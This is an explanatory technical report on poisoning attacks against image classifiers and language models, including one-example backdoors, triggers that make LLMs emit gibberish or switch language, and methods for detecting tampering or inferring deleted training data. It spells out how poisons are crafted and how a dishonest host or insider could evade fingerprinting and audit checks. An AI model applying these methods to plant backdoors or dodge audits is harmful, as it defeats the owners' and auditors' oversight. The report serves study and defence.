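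The attack worked on all 100 targets tried with a third class, cats, and 2,700 clean photographs. Shafahi and colleagues argue that the last layer can fit every example as long as the examples don't outnumber its weights, and with three classes it had 6,144 weights. That condition seems too weak when there are several classes, because each example constrains several scores. With the same features and ten classes, the photo service's last layer would have 20,480 weights, but its 10,001 pictures would have about 100,000 scores. The layer might still classify every picture correctly, since only the highest score matters, but the weight count alone doesn't guarantee it.

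### Why training every layer makes the attack harder

For the harder case, Shafahi and colleagues let every layer of a smaller network change. They altered a CIFAR-10 picture of a frog so that the network gave it almost the same features as a target airplane, then trained the network on it with the correct label. This time the decision boundary in the last layer hardly moved. Instead, the earlier layers changed so that the altered frog's features became like those of other frogs, while the target's stayed among those of other airplanes. Training thus repaired the flaw in the features that the attack had exploited.

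They made the two harder to separate by blending a faint copy of the target into each base picture:

$$b_{\text{new}} = 0.3\,t + 0.7\,b$$

They also used many different base pictures, so that the network would have to separate the target from all of them at once. With 50 crafted pictures, about 60% of 30 attempts to make the network call a bird a dog succeeded. With so few trials, the standard error is about nine percentage points. The attack needed all three techniques: matching features, blending and varied base pictures.

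Attacks intended to make the network classify an airplane as a frog succeeded for 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of the 50 airplanes that the network classified correctly but with the least confidence. Unusual targets should be easier to attack, though a difference of this size could be due to chance. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that one crafted picture might not be enough even for extreme outliers.

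Fifty pictures are 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, but an attack on a network trained from scratch might require more. The networks in this test started from trained parameters that the attacker knew, and they trained for only ten more passes at a very low learning rate. If a network started from random values, the attacker would have to guess which features it would develop.

### A direction that clean data never use

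The one-poison hypothesis is that a single crafted example can plant a backdoor. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves versions of this for linear classification and linear regression. Its latest version also covers ReLU networks with any number of layers, under strict conditions.

The linear case is easiest to see when the clean data leave one direction unused. Suppose a corner pixel is black, with a value of zero, in every training picture. A linear classifier with labels of +1 and −1 learns its weights w by minimising

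$$\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C \sum_i \max(0,\; 1 - y_i\, w \cdot x_i)$$

An example adds nothing to the sum once its score has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1. The constant C sets how much the examples count compared with weight decay. The attacker adds one example, labeled +1, that is black except for the corner pixel, which has value r.

Let c be the weight on the corner pixel. Clean pictures don't depend on c, and the crafted example depends on nothing else, so training solves two separate problems. For the corner pixel, it minimises

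$$\frac{1}{2}c^2 + C \max(0,\; 1 - cr)$$

If r is greater than 1/√C, the solution is c = 1/r, which gives the crafted example a score of 1. The other weights are the same as without the attack, so every clean picture keeps the same score. But adding αr to the corner pixel of any picture raises its score by α. If clean scores lie between −B and B, setting α to B puts any picture in the attacker's class.

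For example, if C = 1 and r = 2, then c = 0.5. Raising the corner pixel by 6 then moves a picture's score from −3 to zero, which Peinemann and colleagues count as class +1. Making r larger than necessary doesn't help the attacker, because c shrinks and the attacker must later use a stronger pattern.

The earlier guarantee of order 1/n doesn't rule this out. It limited the parameter shift from replacing one example to 4L/(λn), where λ is the strength of weight decay when the loss is an average. Dividing the objective above by Cn turns the sum into an average and gives λ = 1/(Cn). The limit then becomes 4LC, which doesn't depend on n. L is at least the length of the crafted input, and the attacker chooses that length.

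The attack works similarly on linear regression, but the crafted example has less influence on training as the model's prediction for it approaches its label, so the attacker may need a longer input. The pattern must also produce a specific number, not just the right sign, so the proof assumes the attacker can query the trained model to adjust the pattern's strength.

Peinemann and colleagues checked the unused-direction result by adding a feature that was always zero in the clean data. The clean and poisoned linear models gave the same predictions, to two decimal places, on 100 random test examples.

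### Random directions

An attacker who doesn't know of an unused direction can choose one at random. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given picture. Suppose the cosine of the angle between the crafted input and each clean input is at most τ in size, and no clean input is longer than R. At the minimum of the loss, w is C times the sum of yx over the examples whose scores still fall short of 1 (plus a partial contribution from any exactly at 1). If the crafted example fell short, its own score would be at least

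$$Cr^2 - C n \tau R\, r$$

When r is large enough, this exceeds 1, a contradiction. The crafted example must therefore reach a score of at least 1, as the backdoor requires.

For this calculation, the attacker needs to know the number of training examples, their maximum length, the learning algorithm, the strength of weight decay and the range of the scores, but not any individual example. The size of the training set now matters, though. With 10,000 pictures of 3,072 dimensions, all the cosines are below about 0.09 with 99% probability, so r has to be more than roughly 900 times the length of the longest clean picture, and no valid image file could contain such an input.

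This requirement is very pessimistic because it assumes that every clean example pushes against the crafted one as hard as possible. In practice, many clean examples have scores beyond 1 and no longer contribute, and the pushes from the two classes partly cancel. Peinemann and colleagues found that much shorter inputs worked in their experiments.

### What the proof covers in neural networks

For networks, Peinemann and colleagues assume ReLU units without biases, the constants that most networks add to each unit's input. Doubling the input to such a network doubles its output. If the network gives the crafted input x_p a positive score f(x_p), it follows that

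$$f(x + \alpha x_p) = \alpha f\!\left(x_p + \frac{x}{\alpha}\right) \ge \alpha f(x_p) - L\|x\|$$

Here L limits how fast the score changes near x_p, and the attacker has to know such a limit. Once α is large enough, the original picture is only a small disturbance to the pattern, so the score is positive whatever the picture shows.

This step would also work on a clean network of this kind, because a large enough multiple of any input that gets a positive score would overwhelm the original picture in the same way. The crafted training example lets the attacker choose an arbitrary pattern before training and be confident that it will work. How useful that is depends on how large the pattern has to be.

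The harder part is proving that the network learns the crafted example at all. The proof follows the angles between inputs from layer to layer. With random weights, a wide ReLU layer turns an angle θ between two inputs into one whose cosine is about

$$\cos\theta + \frac{\sin\theta - \theta\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

Two perpendicular inputs have a cosine similarity of about 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two. The crafted example therefore becomes less distinct from the clean data in deeper layers, so the attacker has to make it longer to compensate.

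The theorem also assumes two classes, squared error, infinitely small training steps and weights that stay close to their random starting values. It requires extremely wide layers, whose width must grow with 1/δ⁴, where δ is an error allowed in the calculation. For δ = 0.01, this factor alone is 100 million, whereas the widest layer in the experiments had 2,048 units. Peinemann and colleagues say their results are most relevant to networks with very wide layers.

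The theorem doesn't cover biases, convolutional layers, batch normalisation or more than two classes. It also doesn't cover networks whose features change substantially during training. The network in the *Poison Frogs* experiment resisted a single crafted picture because its features changed in this way. It is still unknown whether one example can provably plant a backdoor in an ordinary deep network.

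The limit on harm to ordinary predictions is also weaker for networks than in the unused-direction case. Clean data make up all but 1/n of the poisoned distribution. On clean data, the average deviation from the best possible predictor is therefore at most n/(n − 1) times the average deviation on the whole poisoned distribution, or about 1.0001 times for 10,000 examples. This bound keeps the harm small only if training does well on the poisoned distribution, and a small average still allows a few flipped predictions. The calculation also gives each training example a 1/n chance of being the crafted one, so about 37% of training sets wouldn't contain it at all.

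Peinemann and colleagues also tested the attack on seven datasets, averaging over ten random splits of the data. In every classification task, the model gave the attacker's label to all test inputs with the pattern, and accuracy on clean inputs fell modestly at most. In one test, a network with five hidden layers learned to tell vehicles from animals using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. The crafted example was no longer than the longest clean picture, but the pattern added at test time was about four times as long as that picture. A picture with the pattern would therefore be at least three times as long as any clean one, which ordinary pixel limits might not allow. Peinemann and colleagues didn't study whether a defender could detect the crafted example or the pattern.

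### How favourable the experiments are to the attacker

| Attack | What the owner trains | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | Last layer, 1,800 examples | The network, the target and all the training data | One altered picture flipped 57% of targets |
| Shafahi and colleagues, frozen layers | Last layer, 1,801 examples | The frozen layers and the target | One crafted picture flipped 100% of targets |
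| Shafahi and colleagues, no frozen layers | All layers, about 50,000 examples | The starting parameters and the target | One picture failed in a demonstration; 50 worked about 60% of the time |
| Peinemann and colleagues | A linear model or a ReLU network | Training settings, limits on the data and control of inputs at the time of use | One example made every input with the pattern receive the attacker's label |

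Developers with little data often freeze most of the network. This puts their services at real risk, because an attacker can study the frozen features in advance and training can't repair them. The CIFAR-10 result from Peinemann and colleagues shows that one example can also succeed without frozen layers, but their attacker can alter inputs when the classifier is used. The attacker in *Poison Frogs* has the more difficult task of causing an error on an unaltered photograph.

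The frozen-layer experiments used at most 2,701 training examples. With more than a few thousand, the last layer may no longer be able to fit every example, and additional examples near the target can keep the boundary from moving. These experiments don't show how quickly the success rate would fall as the training set grows.

Data augmentation, which randomly crops, mirrors or otherwise alters the training pictures, should also make the attacks harder. A crafted picture that matches the target's features exactly may match them poorly after cropping, which makes the target less likely to cross the boundary with it. Cropping can also move a pattern out of an unused corner. The attacker can try to design a picture that works under many different alterations, as Nguyen and Nguyen did for their attack on test-time adaptation, but one picture then has to meet many more requirements.

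Whether an attacker could realistically have the necessary knowledge depends on the service. The frozen layers are easy to obtain if they come from a published network, but the attacker in *Poison Frogs* also needs the exact target photograph, because another photograph of the same dog may have quite different features. The attack by Peinemann and colleagues requires less knowledge of the training data, but someone must add a pattern, possibly a conspicuous one, to each picture that the attacker wants misclassified.

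### The number or the fraction of poisoned examples

A single crafted example can have a non-negligible effect even among 10,000 others if it lies in a direction that they don't use. No other example counteracts it in that direction, whereas many correctly labelled tabbies would counteract a mislabelled one. The condition r > 1/√C doesn't depend on n, the number of training examples.

That depends on how the owner sets weight decay, however. If the loss is an average and λ is fixed, then C = 1/(λn), and an attacker who adds k copies of the crafted example needs

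$$k\,r^2 > \lambda n$$

With λ = 0.0001 and r = 2, one copy is enough for 10,000 training examples, but a million examples require more than 25 copies, because the number needed grows in proportion to the dataset. If C is fixed instead of λ, the number of copies needed doesn't change. Both results assume that training reaches the minimum. A model that trains on each example only once takes a single step on each crafted example, and that step doesn't get smaller as the dataset grows.

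The strongest recent evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their fraction of the training data comes from language models, which generate text rather than classify it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred randomly chosen tokens, the word fragments that the model reads and writes. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

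The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents were 0.00016% of their training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden the effect of diluting the poison with more clean text. But Souly and colleagues also halved and doubled the training data for two of the smaller sizes, and the attack remained about equally effective.

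In further experiments, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The model needed more poisoned examples when many were in the same batch, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate gradient steps. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their fraction of the training data when they fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

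These results don't show that one example is enough, and a document containing hundreds of random tokens isn't equivalent to one labelled picture. But if the same pattern held for image classifiers, collecting more ordinary pictures would do little to protect the photo service from a backdoor whose trigger appears only in the attacker's uploads.

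## Detecting that a model has changed

An owner who suspects that somebody has trained an approved classifier on one extra example can compare the deployed parameters with the approved ones, compare the two models' predictions, or check the training record. Comparing parameters is by far the most sensitive method, but many owners and nearly all outside auditors lack the access it requires.

### Comparing parameter files

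A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The photo service can store the hash of its 28-kilobyte parameter file when it approves the model, then compute the hash again whenever it wants to check whether the file has changed. If somebody has changed one bit of one parameter, about half of the hash's 256 bits will differ.

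About half the bits of a cryptographic hash change whether somebody has altered one weight or replaced the whole network, so the hash doesn't show the size of the change. Some changes alter the hash without affecting predictions, such as swapping two units along with their connections. If the hash covers only the parameters, somebody could also edit the list of class names so that the output for cats reads "truck" without changing the hash. The service should therefore hash everything that affects the answer, including the class names and the code that resizes pictures.

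Authorised updates also change the hash, so the service needs a list of approved hashes, each digitally signed by the person who approved that version. A deployed model is unapproved if its hash is not on the list. But if the tabby was already labelled "truck" when the service approved the model, the hashes will match despite the error. Retraining on corrected data can't provide a useful hash for comparison, because retraining noise changes the parameters even when the data is the same.

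Hashes are also of little use when another company runs the model and may be dishonest. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, point out that such a host can keep the original file and compute the hash the customer expects from that. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, add that direct access to models built into devices is often impractical. In both situations the owner can still send the model pictures and look at its answers.

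### The cost of ordinary queries

Suppose a change has flipped a share p of all predictions, and an auditor sends s randomly chosen pictures. The auditor compares each answer with the approved model's answer for the same picture. If the queries are independent, they all miss the change with probability (1 − p)ˢ. To see at least one flip with probability c, the auditor needs

$$s \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

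| Share of predictions flipped | Queries for a 95% chance | Queries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A 95% chance of seeing at least one flipped prediction takes roughly 3/p test pictures, where p is the share of predictions that flip. Fully retraining a network like Summers and Dinneen's 14-layer one flips about 10% of predictions, so 29 pictures would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting an online step that flips 0.1% with the same chance takes 2,995. The service's 1,000 test pictures would reveal such a step only 63% of the time. If none of their predictions flips, the service can be 95% confident only that the share is below about 0.3%.

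The share p is measured over the kind of pictures the auditor sends. If an update affects only hairless cats and the auditor has no pictures of hairless cats, no number of queries will reveal it. Ordinary pictures also won't reveal a backdoor whose pattern never appears in them, unless planting it changed other predictions too. Ten photographs from one series aren't ten independent queries, because their predictions tend to flip together.

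The formula assumes that the host returns only the predicted class. If the host also returns probabilities, an auditor may need far fewer queries. In the first section's invented example, the attack on the dog photograph didn't change the predicted class of any test picture, but it lowered the highest probability for each one by 0.01. A single query would have revealed the attack if the host had returned probabilities to three decimal places.

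### Inputs that respond strongly to the weights

Fingerprint queries, which the auditor designs with the help of the approved model, reduce the cost by raising p. He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), look for pictures whose outputs respond strongly to the weights. The auditor doesn't know how the weights W will change, so the method makes the gradients of the outputs f_i with respect to W as long as possible:

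$$\max_x \; \sum_i \|\nabla_W f_i(W, x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_0\| \le \epsilon$$

Here x₀ is an ordinary picture, and the limit ε keeps the query looking like one. When the change is in a random direction, doubling the length of the gradient typically doubles the response. A change perpendicular to every gradient would produce almost no response.

The direction of a one-example update depends on the example. When the service trains only the last layer, a step on the tabby doesn't change the model's output for a query that shares no active features with it, however large the query's gradients are. To address this, He and colleagues generate 500 candidates and choose a small set that together activates as many units as possible. Their method considers only the last layer's weights, because all the attacks they knew of had to change that layer.

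The experiments covered four kinds of tampering. Tampering counted as detected if at least one query got a different label. The last column of the table is calculated from the number of ordinary pictures needed to reach the same detection rates.

| Tampering | Missed with 1 query | Missed with 2 | Missed with 3 | Ordinary pictures flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face classifier | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 22% |
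| Stop signs misread as anything else | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 5% |
| Stop signs misread as a speed limit | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 6% |
| Compression to a quarter of the size | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 4% |

These are good results, but the changes were large. Even the mildest flipped about one ordinary picture in 28, while the online step above flips one in 1,000. None of the tests involved a change caused by just one training example. He and colleagues repeated each measurement 10,000 times, so the rates are precise for these four attacks, but they are weak evidence about other attacks.

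More detailed answers from the host also made the backdoor easier to detect. A single query missed it 5.93% of the time when the host returned only the top label, 0.43% of the time when the host also returned that label's probability to two decimal places, and never when the host returned the top three labels without probabilities.

### Inputs where several classes meet

If the host returns only the top label, a strong response in the scores can still leave the same class in front. Intersecting-boundary-sensitive fingerprinting, or IBSF, starts from the margin instead. Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, take an ordinary picture, choose its K most probable classes, and make small changes to the pixels that increase

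$$-\sum_{k \in T} p_k \ln p_k$$

where T is the set of chosen classes. When K is three or more, this is largest if every class in T has probability 1/K, so the picture lies at a point where K classes meet. When K is two, the best solution gives each of them a probability of about 0.37 and leaves 0.26 for the other classes, but the two still tie for the lead.

Bai and colleagues prove that the expected sensitivity is ln K, which grows with the number of classes, K. They measure sensitivity by the cross-entropy between the predictions before and after tampering, and assume that the average change in each probability is zero. Under that assumption, the formula gives ln K for any amount of tampering, including none, so the proof is less informative than it looks.

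More classes should help for a simpler reason. Suppose K classes are almost exactly tied and a change disturbs their scores at random, without favouring any class. Each class is then equally likely to end up with the highest score, so the label changes with probability 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. This holds however small the change is, as long as it moves the scores by more than the tiny gaps between them.

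Unlike He and colleagues, they tested changes caused by one training example. In one test, they gave a randomly chosen example a random wrong label and fine-tuned every layer of the trained network. In the other, they gave the example the label of the closest wrong class in the last hidden layer and fine-tuned only the last layer, to keep the change as small as possible. In this report's terms, both tests are online updates with a mislabelled example.

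For the last-layer version on CIFAR-10, a single query detected the change in 35.7% of tests with two classes and 65.2% with ten. These rates are lower than the simple argument implies, perhaps because some changes were too small to overcome the remaining differences between the scores, or favoured the class that already had the highest score. With five queries and enough classes, the method detected every change in both tests on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet. This result is plausible, since five queries with a 65.2% chance each would detect a change 99.5% of the time if they were independent.

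The method may still be less reliable than a rate of 100% suggests. Each result covers 1,000 tests but only ten altered networks, each tested with 100 different sets of queries. If a quarter of such changes were undetectable, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the ten networks had one. Bai and colleagues also don't report the learning rate or the number of steps for these two tests. In the photo service's case, fine-tuning until the network predicts the wrong label would take about 40 steps, which would change the network much more than a single step.

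Neither test involved deleting an example or including a wrong label in the original training. Deletion followed by full retraining should be easier to notice, because retraining changes so many predictions even when no example is removed. The auditor would learn that the service had retrained its model, but not whether it had left out a picture.

Generating one of these queries for the CIFAR-10 network took 0.17 seconds on a single graphics card, so a service that updates its model every day could make 1,000 new ones for each approved version in about three minutes. It would need new queries each time because an approved update can change the answers just as a hostile one can.

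### Steeper boundaries

A later method from some of the same researchers, steep-decision-boundary fingerprinting, looks for ties at which the scores are also easy to move. Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SDBF*, combine this with a strategy for spreading the queries over different parts of the boundary. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, summarise the objective as

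$$\min_x \; \operatorname{Var}(s_T) - \lambda \|s_T\|$$

where s_T is the list of raw scores for the K chosen classes, before the network turns them into probabilities. A low variance means that the classes are nearly tied. The second term rewards large scores, and λ sets its weight. Large scores usually come from large features, and since the last layer multiplies its weights by the features, the same change in the weights then has a larger effect on the scores.

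The experiments included unlearning, online learning and fine-tuning the last layer at a learning rate of 0.00001. These are the detection rates for one query on ImageNet:

| Method | Fine-tuning at 0.00001 | Unlearning | Online learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive samples | 35.4% | 43.1% | 56.8% |
| IBSF, two classes | 56.3% | 68.8% | 66.1% |
| IBSF, ten classes | 88.7% | 89.2% | 90.5% |
| SDBF, two classes | 62.1% | 76.4% | 73.9% |
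| SDBF, ten classes | 91.4% | 93.9% | 93.5% |

Going from two classes to ten raises the detection rate much more than seeking steeper boundaries, which adds less than five percentage points when there are ten classes. If one query detects the change 91.4% of the time, two independent queries would detect it more than 99% of the time.

The results don't include the number of examples used for unlearning and online learning, so the fine-tuning test is the closest evidence, though indirect, for a change as small as one example's. The test's learning rate is a thousand times smaller than the photo service's 0.01, but a thousand small steps in the same direction would move the weights as far as one step at 0.01.

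In an independent comparison, Hoque and colleagues made 270 altered models using six kinds of tampering, including last-layer fine-tuning. They measured how much more often the predicted label changed for fingerprint queries than for ordinary pictures. The difference averaged 42 percentage points for SDBF, 39 for IBSF and only 6 for sensitive samples.

An average like this can't be used directly in the formula for the number of queries. Suppose half of all changes flip the answer to each query with a probability of 80% and the other half never flip any. The average is 40%, so the formula gives six queries for a 95% chance of detection, but even a thousand would detect only half of the changes. One-example updates are likely to be among the hardest to detect.

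Hoque and colleagues also find that a dishonest host can recognise fingerprint queries, so unchanged answers are weaker evidence that the model is the same when the host has a reason to cheat.

### Missed changes and false alarms

Le Merrer and Trédan tested how small a change fingerprint queries can detect. They took a digit classifier with about 670,000 parameters and set all weights below a threshold to zero, gradually raising the threshold. At 0.003, accuracy on the 10,000 test images was still 98.49%. At 0.004, accuracy had changed slightly, but none of their 100 fingerprint queries got a different label. The queries were test images whose predicted labels had changed when the researchers randomly disturbed the weights, and points closer to the decision boundary might have worked better. But a method that uses only predicted labels can't detect a change that doesn't alter the label of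 any input.

Queries only need to resemble real pictures if they must be hidden from the host. Le Merrer and Trédan also tried images of random black and white pixels, which they could make without knowledge of the model. Adding a backdoor to a digit classifier changed the labels it gave to about 45% of these images, compared with 5% of ordinary digits. Training keeps the decision boundaries in place near the training data but hardly constrains them elsewhere, where they can move a long way without affecting accuracy.

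Fragile watermarks serve the same purpose as fingerprint queries. An ordinary watermark is a set of unusual answers that an owner builds into a model to prove ownership. It is meant to survive later changes, whereas a fragile watermark is meant to break after any change. Building one in during training alters the model and can reduce its accuracy, but some versions only choose inputs and leave the model unchanged. One design uses pairs of inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary, so that the boundary is likely to cross one of them whichever way it moves.

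He and colleagues say that their method guarantees zero false alarms, and Le Merrer and Trédan say the same of theirs. Both claims assume that an unchanged model always gives the same answer. This may fail for inputs whose top two scores are almost equal, because small variations in processing could change their labels. Graphics processors can produce slightly different results from one run to the next, and a host may use several kinds of processor or compress pictures before classifying them. An auditor can run each query many times on the approved model, under all the conditions the host might use, and discard those whose labels vary, but this also removes the queries closest to the boundary, which are the most sensitive to small changes in the model.

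### Rechecking the training

If an owner can't tell a hostile change from an approved one by inspecting the model, a record of how the model was trained may make that possible. Berghoff proposed in 2020 that standard cryptographic methods could make the integrity of a training procedure verifiable. The photo service's record could start with a hash of the approved training data and the random seed. After every gradient step, the service would save the parameters and list the pictures in the batch. Each entry would include the hash of the previous one, so nobody could alter an old entry without changing all the later ones.

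An auditor can check any step on its own by loading the parameters saved before it, applying the recorded batch and comparing the result with the parameters saved after it. If an insider secretly used one extra picture at step 1,700 of 5,000, that step fails the check, but all the later steps pass because the service carried them out correctly from the altered parameters.

Checking every step takes as much computation as training, so the auditor may choose a random fraction q. If the record has T steps and the auditor checks qT of them, the altered step is among them with probability

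$$\frac{qT}{T} = q$$

An auditor who checks 5% of the training steps has only a 5% chance of catching a single altered step, whether the training had a thousand steps or a million. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the auditor must check 95% of the steps. The auditor must also choose which steps to check after the service has finalized the training record, or an insider could alter only steps that nobody will check.

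If k steps are altered, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. A changed label is therefore much easier to catch than a single extra step within the record, because it affects many steps. Suppose an insider changes the tabby's label to "truck" after the service has hashed the approved data, and training lasts 50 passes. The tabby appears in one batch per pass, so 50 steps use the wrong label. An auditor who checks 5% of all steps, and compares the labels in each batch with the approved data, has about a 92% chance of finding the change. An extra step after the record ends is even easier to catch, because the deployed model's hash won't match the last entry.

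Like a hash of the parameters, the record can't reveal a wrong label or a crafted picture that was already in the approved data. The owner would have to examine the data to find these, although the record guarantees that the model trained on exactly that data.

Exact comparison also requires the auditor's processor to reproduce the service's results to the last bit. Otherwise the auditor has to accept small differences, and an insider could hide a change that small. Rounding differences grow during training, so the auditor has to accept larger differences when repeating all the steps from the start than when checking each step separately. Saved versions of the photo service's small network take little space, but 5,000 versions of a network with 25 million parameters take 500 gigabytes.

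### Certificates of limited change

A company that fine-tunes a model for a customer may not want to reveal its parameters or training data. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, Shang and Chen (2026) propose that the company instead prove that the new model stayed within agreed limits of an approved one. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment to each model's parameters, which hides their values but prevents the company from changing them later. It then gives the customer a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the difference between the models is within the limits and reveals nothing else about that difference.

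The limits can take three forms:

- A limit on size keeps the overall change in each layer's weights below a chosen value.
- A limit on rank requires the change to be a sum of at most r simple patterns, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers. Popular methods for fine-tuning large models produce changes of this kind.
- A limit on sparsity allows at most k parameters to change.

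Shang and Chen show that some such structure is necessary, because a proof about an arbitrary change has to grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

For the limit on size, the proof uses random projections. A public source of randomness assigns +1 or −1 to every parameter, and the company adds up all the changes with these signs:

$$z = \sum_j r_j \Delta_j$$

The average of z is zero because the signs cancel, but the average of z² is exactly the sum of the squared changes. A large change therefore tends to produce large values of z. The company repeats the calculation with many sets of signs and proves, without disclosing the values, that none of them exceeds a threshold.

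The threshold has to leave room for chance, so the test is less strict than the stated limit suggests. With 100 projections and a 1% allowance for wrongly rejecting an honest company, Shang and Chen's formula sets the threshold at about 4.5 times the limit. A change spread over many parameters would then fail about 93% of the time if it were twice the permitted length, but only about 0.5% of the time if it were 10% too long. The derivation also has a problem, because the projections measure Euclidean length but the paper states the limit in terms of the spectral norm, which is the most that the change can stretch any input of length one. For some 100-by-100 matrices, the Euclidean length is ten times the spectral norm, so the test might reject an honest company.

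Even a perfect certificate would limit only the parameters. Shang and Chen say that it doesn't certify behaviour, since small changes in a network can have disproportionate effects. One-example updates show the difficulty with each kind of limit.

Take the limit on rank. If the service trains only the last layer, a step on a picture x changes that layer's weights by

$$\Delta = -\eta\,(p - y)\, h(x)^{\top}$$

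Here p, y and h(x) are the lists of predicted probabilities, label values and features. The change is one column multiplied by one row, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change can have. Repeating the step on the same picture changes the column but not the row. The total change therefore still has rank one after 40 steps, when the network classifies the tabby as a truck, and after 40,000, so a customer who permits changes of up to rank four also permits this one.

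A limit on the size of a change restricts the number of steps, but it would have to be very tight to protect every prediction. The dog photograph in the first section had probabilities of 0.46 for dog and 0.45 for cat, a score margin of about 0.022. If its features have a squared length of 10, the shortest change in the last layer that makes the network classify it as a cat has length 0.022/√20, or about 0.005. At a learning rate of 0.01, one ordinary online step on a picture that the network confidently misclassifies has length about 0.04. A limit that lets the service learn from one genuine mistake therefore also lets an attacker change the prediction for the dog photograph to cat.

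Limiting how many parameters can change doesn't protect a model by itself either. One of the attacks that Bai and colleagues used to test IBSF flips a single, carefully chosen bit in the model's parameters, which can be enough to ruin its accuracy. Because this changes only one parameter, even a limit of one would allow it. A limit on the size of the change might catch it, since flipping one of the bits that set a number's scale can make a small weight enormous, so the two limits work better together.

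Shang and Chen argue that backdoors and similar attacks usually require larger or more complex changes than ordinary fine-tuning does. If so, the certificate would rule out many of them. But a small, simple change can be enough to alter one prediction near a decision boundary. Shang and Chen recommend behavioural tests in addition to the certificate. To detect an attack on one photograph, those tests would have to include that photograph or one very like it.

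## Finding out which example was added, removed or relabelled

Suppose the photo service's classifier gives slightly different scores today than it did yesterday. The owner may want to know which picture caused the change, while the user who asked for the tabby picture to be deleted wants proof that it was. An attacker may want to find out whose picture the service deleted. People who can query or inspect both versions of the model can sometimes answer these questions, even when accuracy has hardly changed.

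### Why two versions reveal more than one

Membership inference means guessing whether an example was in a model's training data. This is difficult with a single model, because a high probability of "cat" for a picture of a tabby may mean that the network trained on that picture or only that tabbies are easy to recognise. Subtracting the model's scores before the change from its scores afterwards removes much of this ambiguity, because an easy picture gets a high probability from both versions.

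The influence formula suggests what is left. Removing an example with gradient g changes the loss on a picture with gradient g′ by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\, g'^{\top} H^{-1} g$$

For the removed example itself, g′ equals g, so its loss rises as long as H has positive curvature in every direction. For an unrelated picture, the loss can rise or fall, and the change is often close to zero. An online step lowers the loss on the new example by about η‖g‖². These changes in loss affect test accuracy only if a test picture is close enough to a decision boundary for its predicted class to flip.

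The rise in loss grows with the square of the gradient. In the one-weight model, removing the example whose label has a probability of 0.95 raises its loss by 0.0000025. If the label had a probability of 0.05, the rise would be 361 times as large. Odd or mislabelled examples should therefore be much easier to identify than typical ones.

### Testing whether a picture was deleted

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack based on this idea. The attacker sends a candidate picture to both versions of the model. He sorts the first version's probabilities from highest to lowest, puts the second version's in the same class order, and either joins the two lists or subtracts one from the other. From the result, a second classifier, the attack model, predicts whether the candidate was deleted or was never in the training data.

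To train the attack model, the attacker builds imitations of the service's classifier from his own data. He deletes one example at a time, retrains, and records the outputs before and after, both for deleted examples and for examples that were never in the training data. Subtracting one list of outputs from the other worked better for models that were about as accurate on new data as on their training data. Joining the two lists worked better for overfitted models, whose high confidence on an example also suggests that it was in the training data.

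Chen and colleagues trained each model on 5,000 examples, then deleted one by fully retraining the model without it. The last two columns of the table show the probability that an attack ranks a deleted example above one that was never in the training set, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Data and model | Accuracy on training / test data | Original model only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
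| Instagram check-ins, logistic regression | 50.8% / 43.9% | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Accident records, decision tree | 72.2% / 70.1% | 0.501 | 0.929 |
| Census records, decision tree | 85.3% / 83.4% | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Census records, small network | 76.7% / 76.3% | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| MNIST, small image network | 95.4% / 95.1% | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 97.5% / 59.2% | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 94.2% / 47.7% | 0.630 | 0.881 |

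The second version helps a lot with logistic regression and decision trees. It hardly helps with the two networks that generalise well, perhaps because random variation between retraining runs hides the effect of deleting one example. Logistic regression varies much less between runs because its loss has no separate minima where different runs could end up.

On CIFAR-10, the comparison overstates how useful the second version is. An attacker who knows the candidate's true label could guess that the original model was trained on every picture it classifies correctly. For ResNet-50, this rule would accept 97.5% of training pictures and 59.2% of others, for a score of 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the attack that uses both versions. For DenseNet, the same rule scores 0.73, so the second version adds more there.

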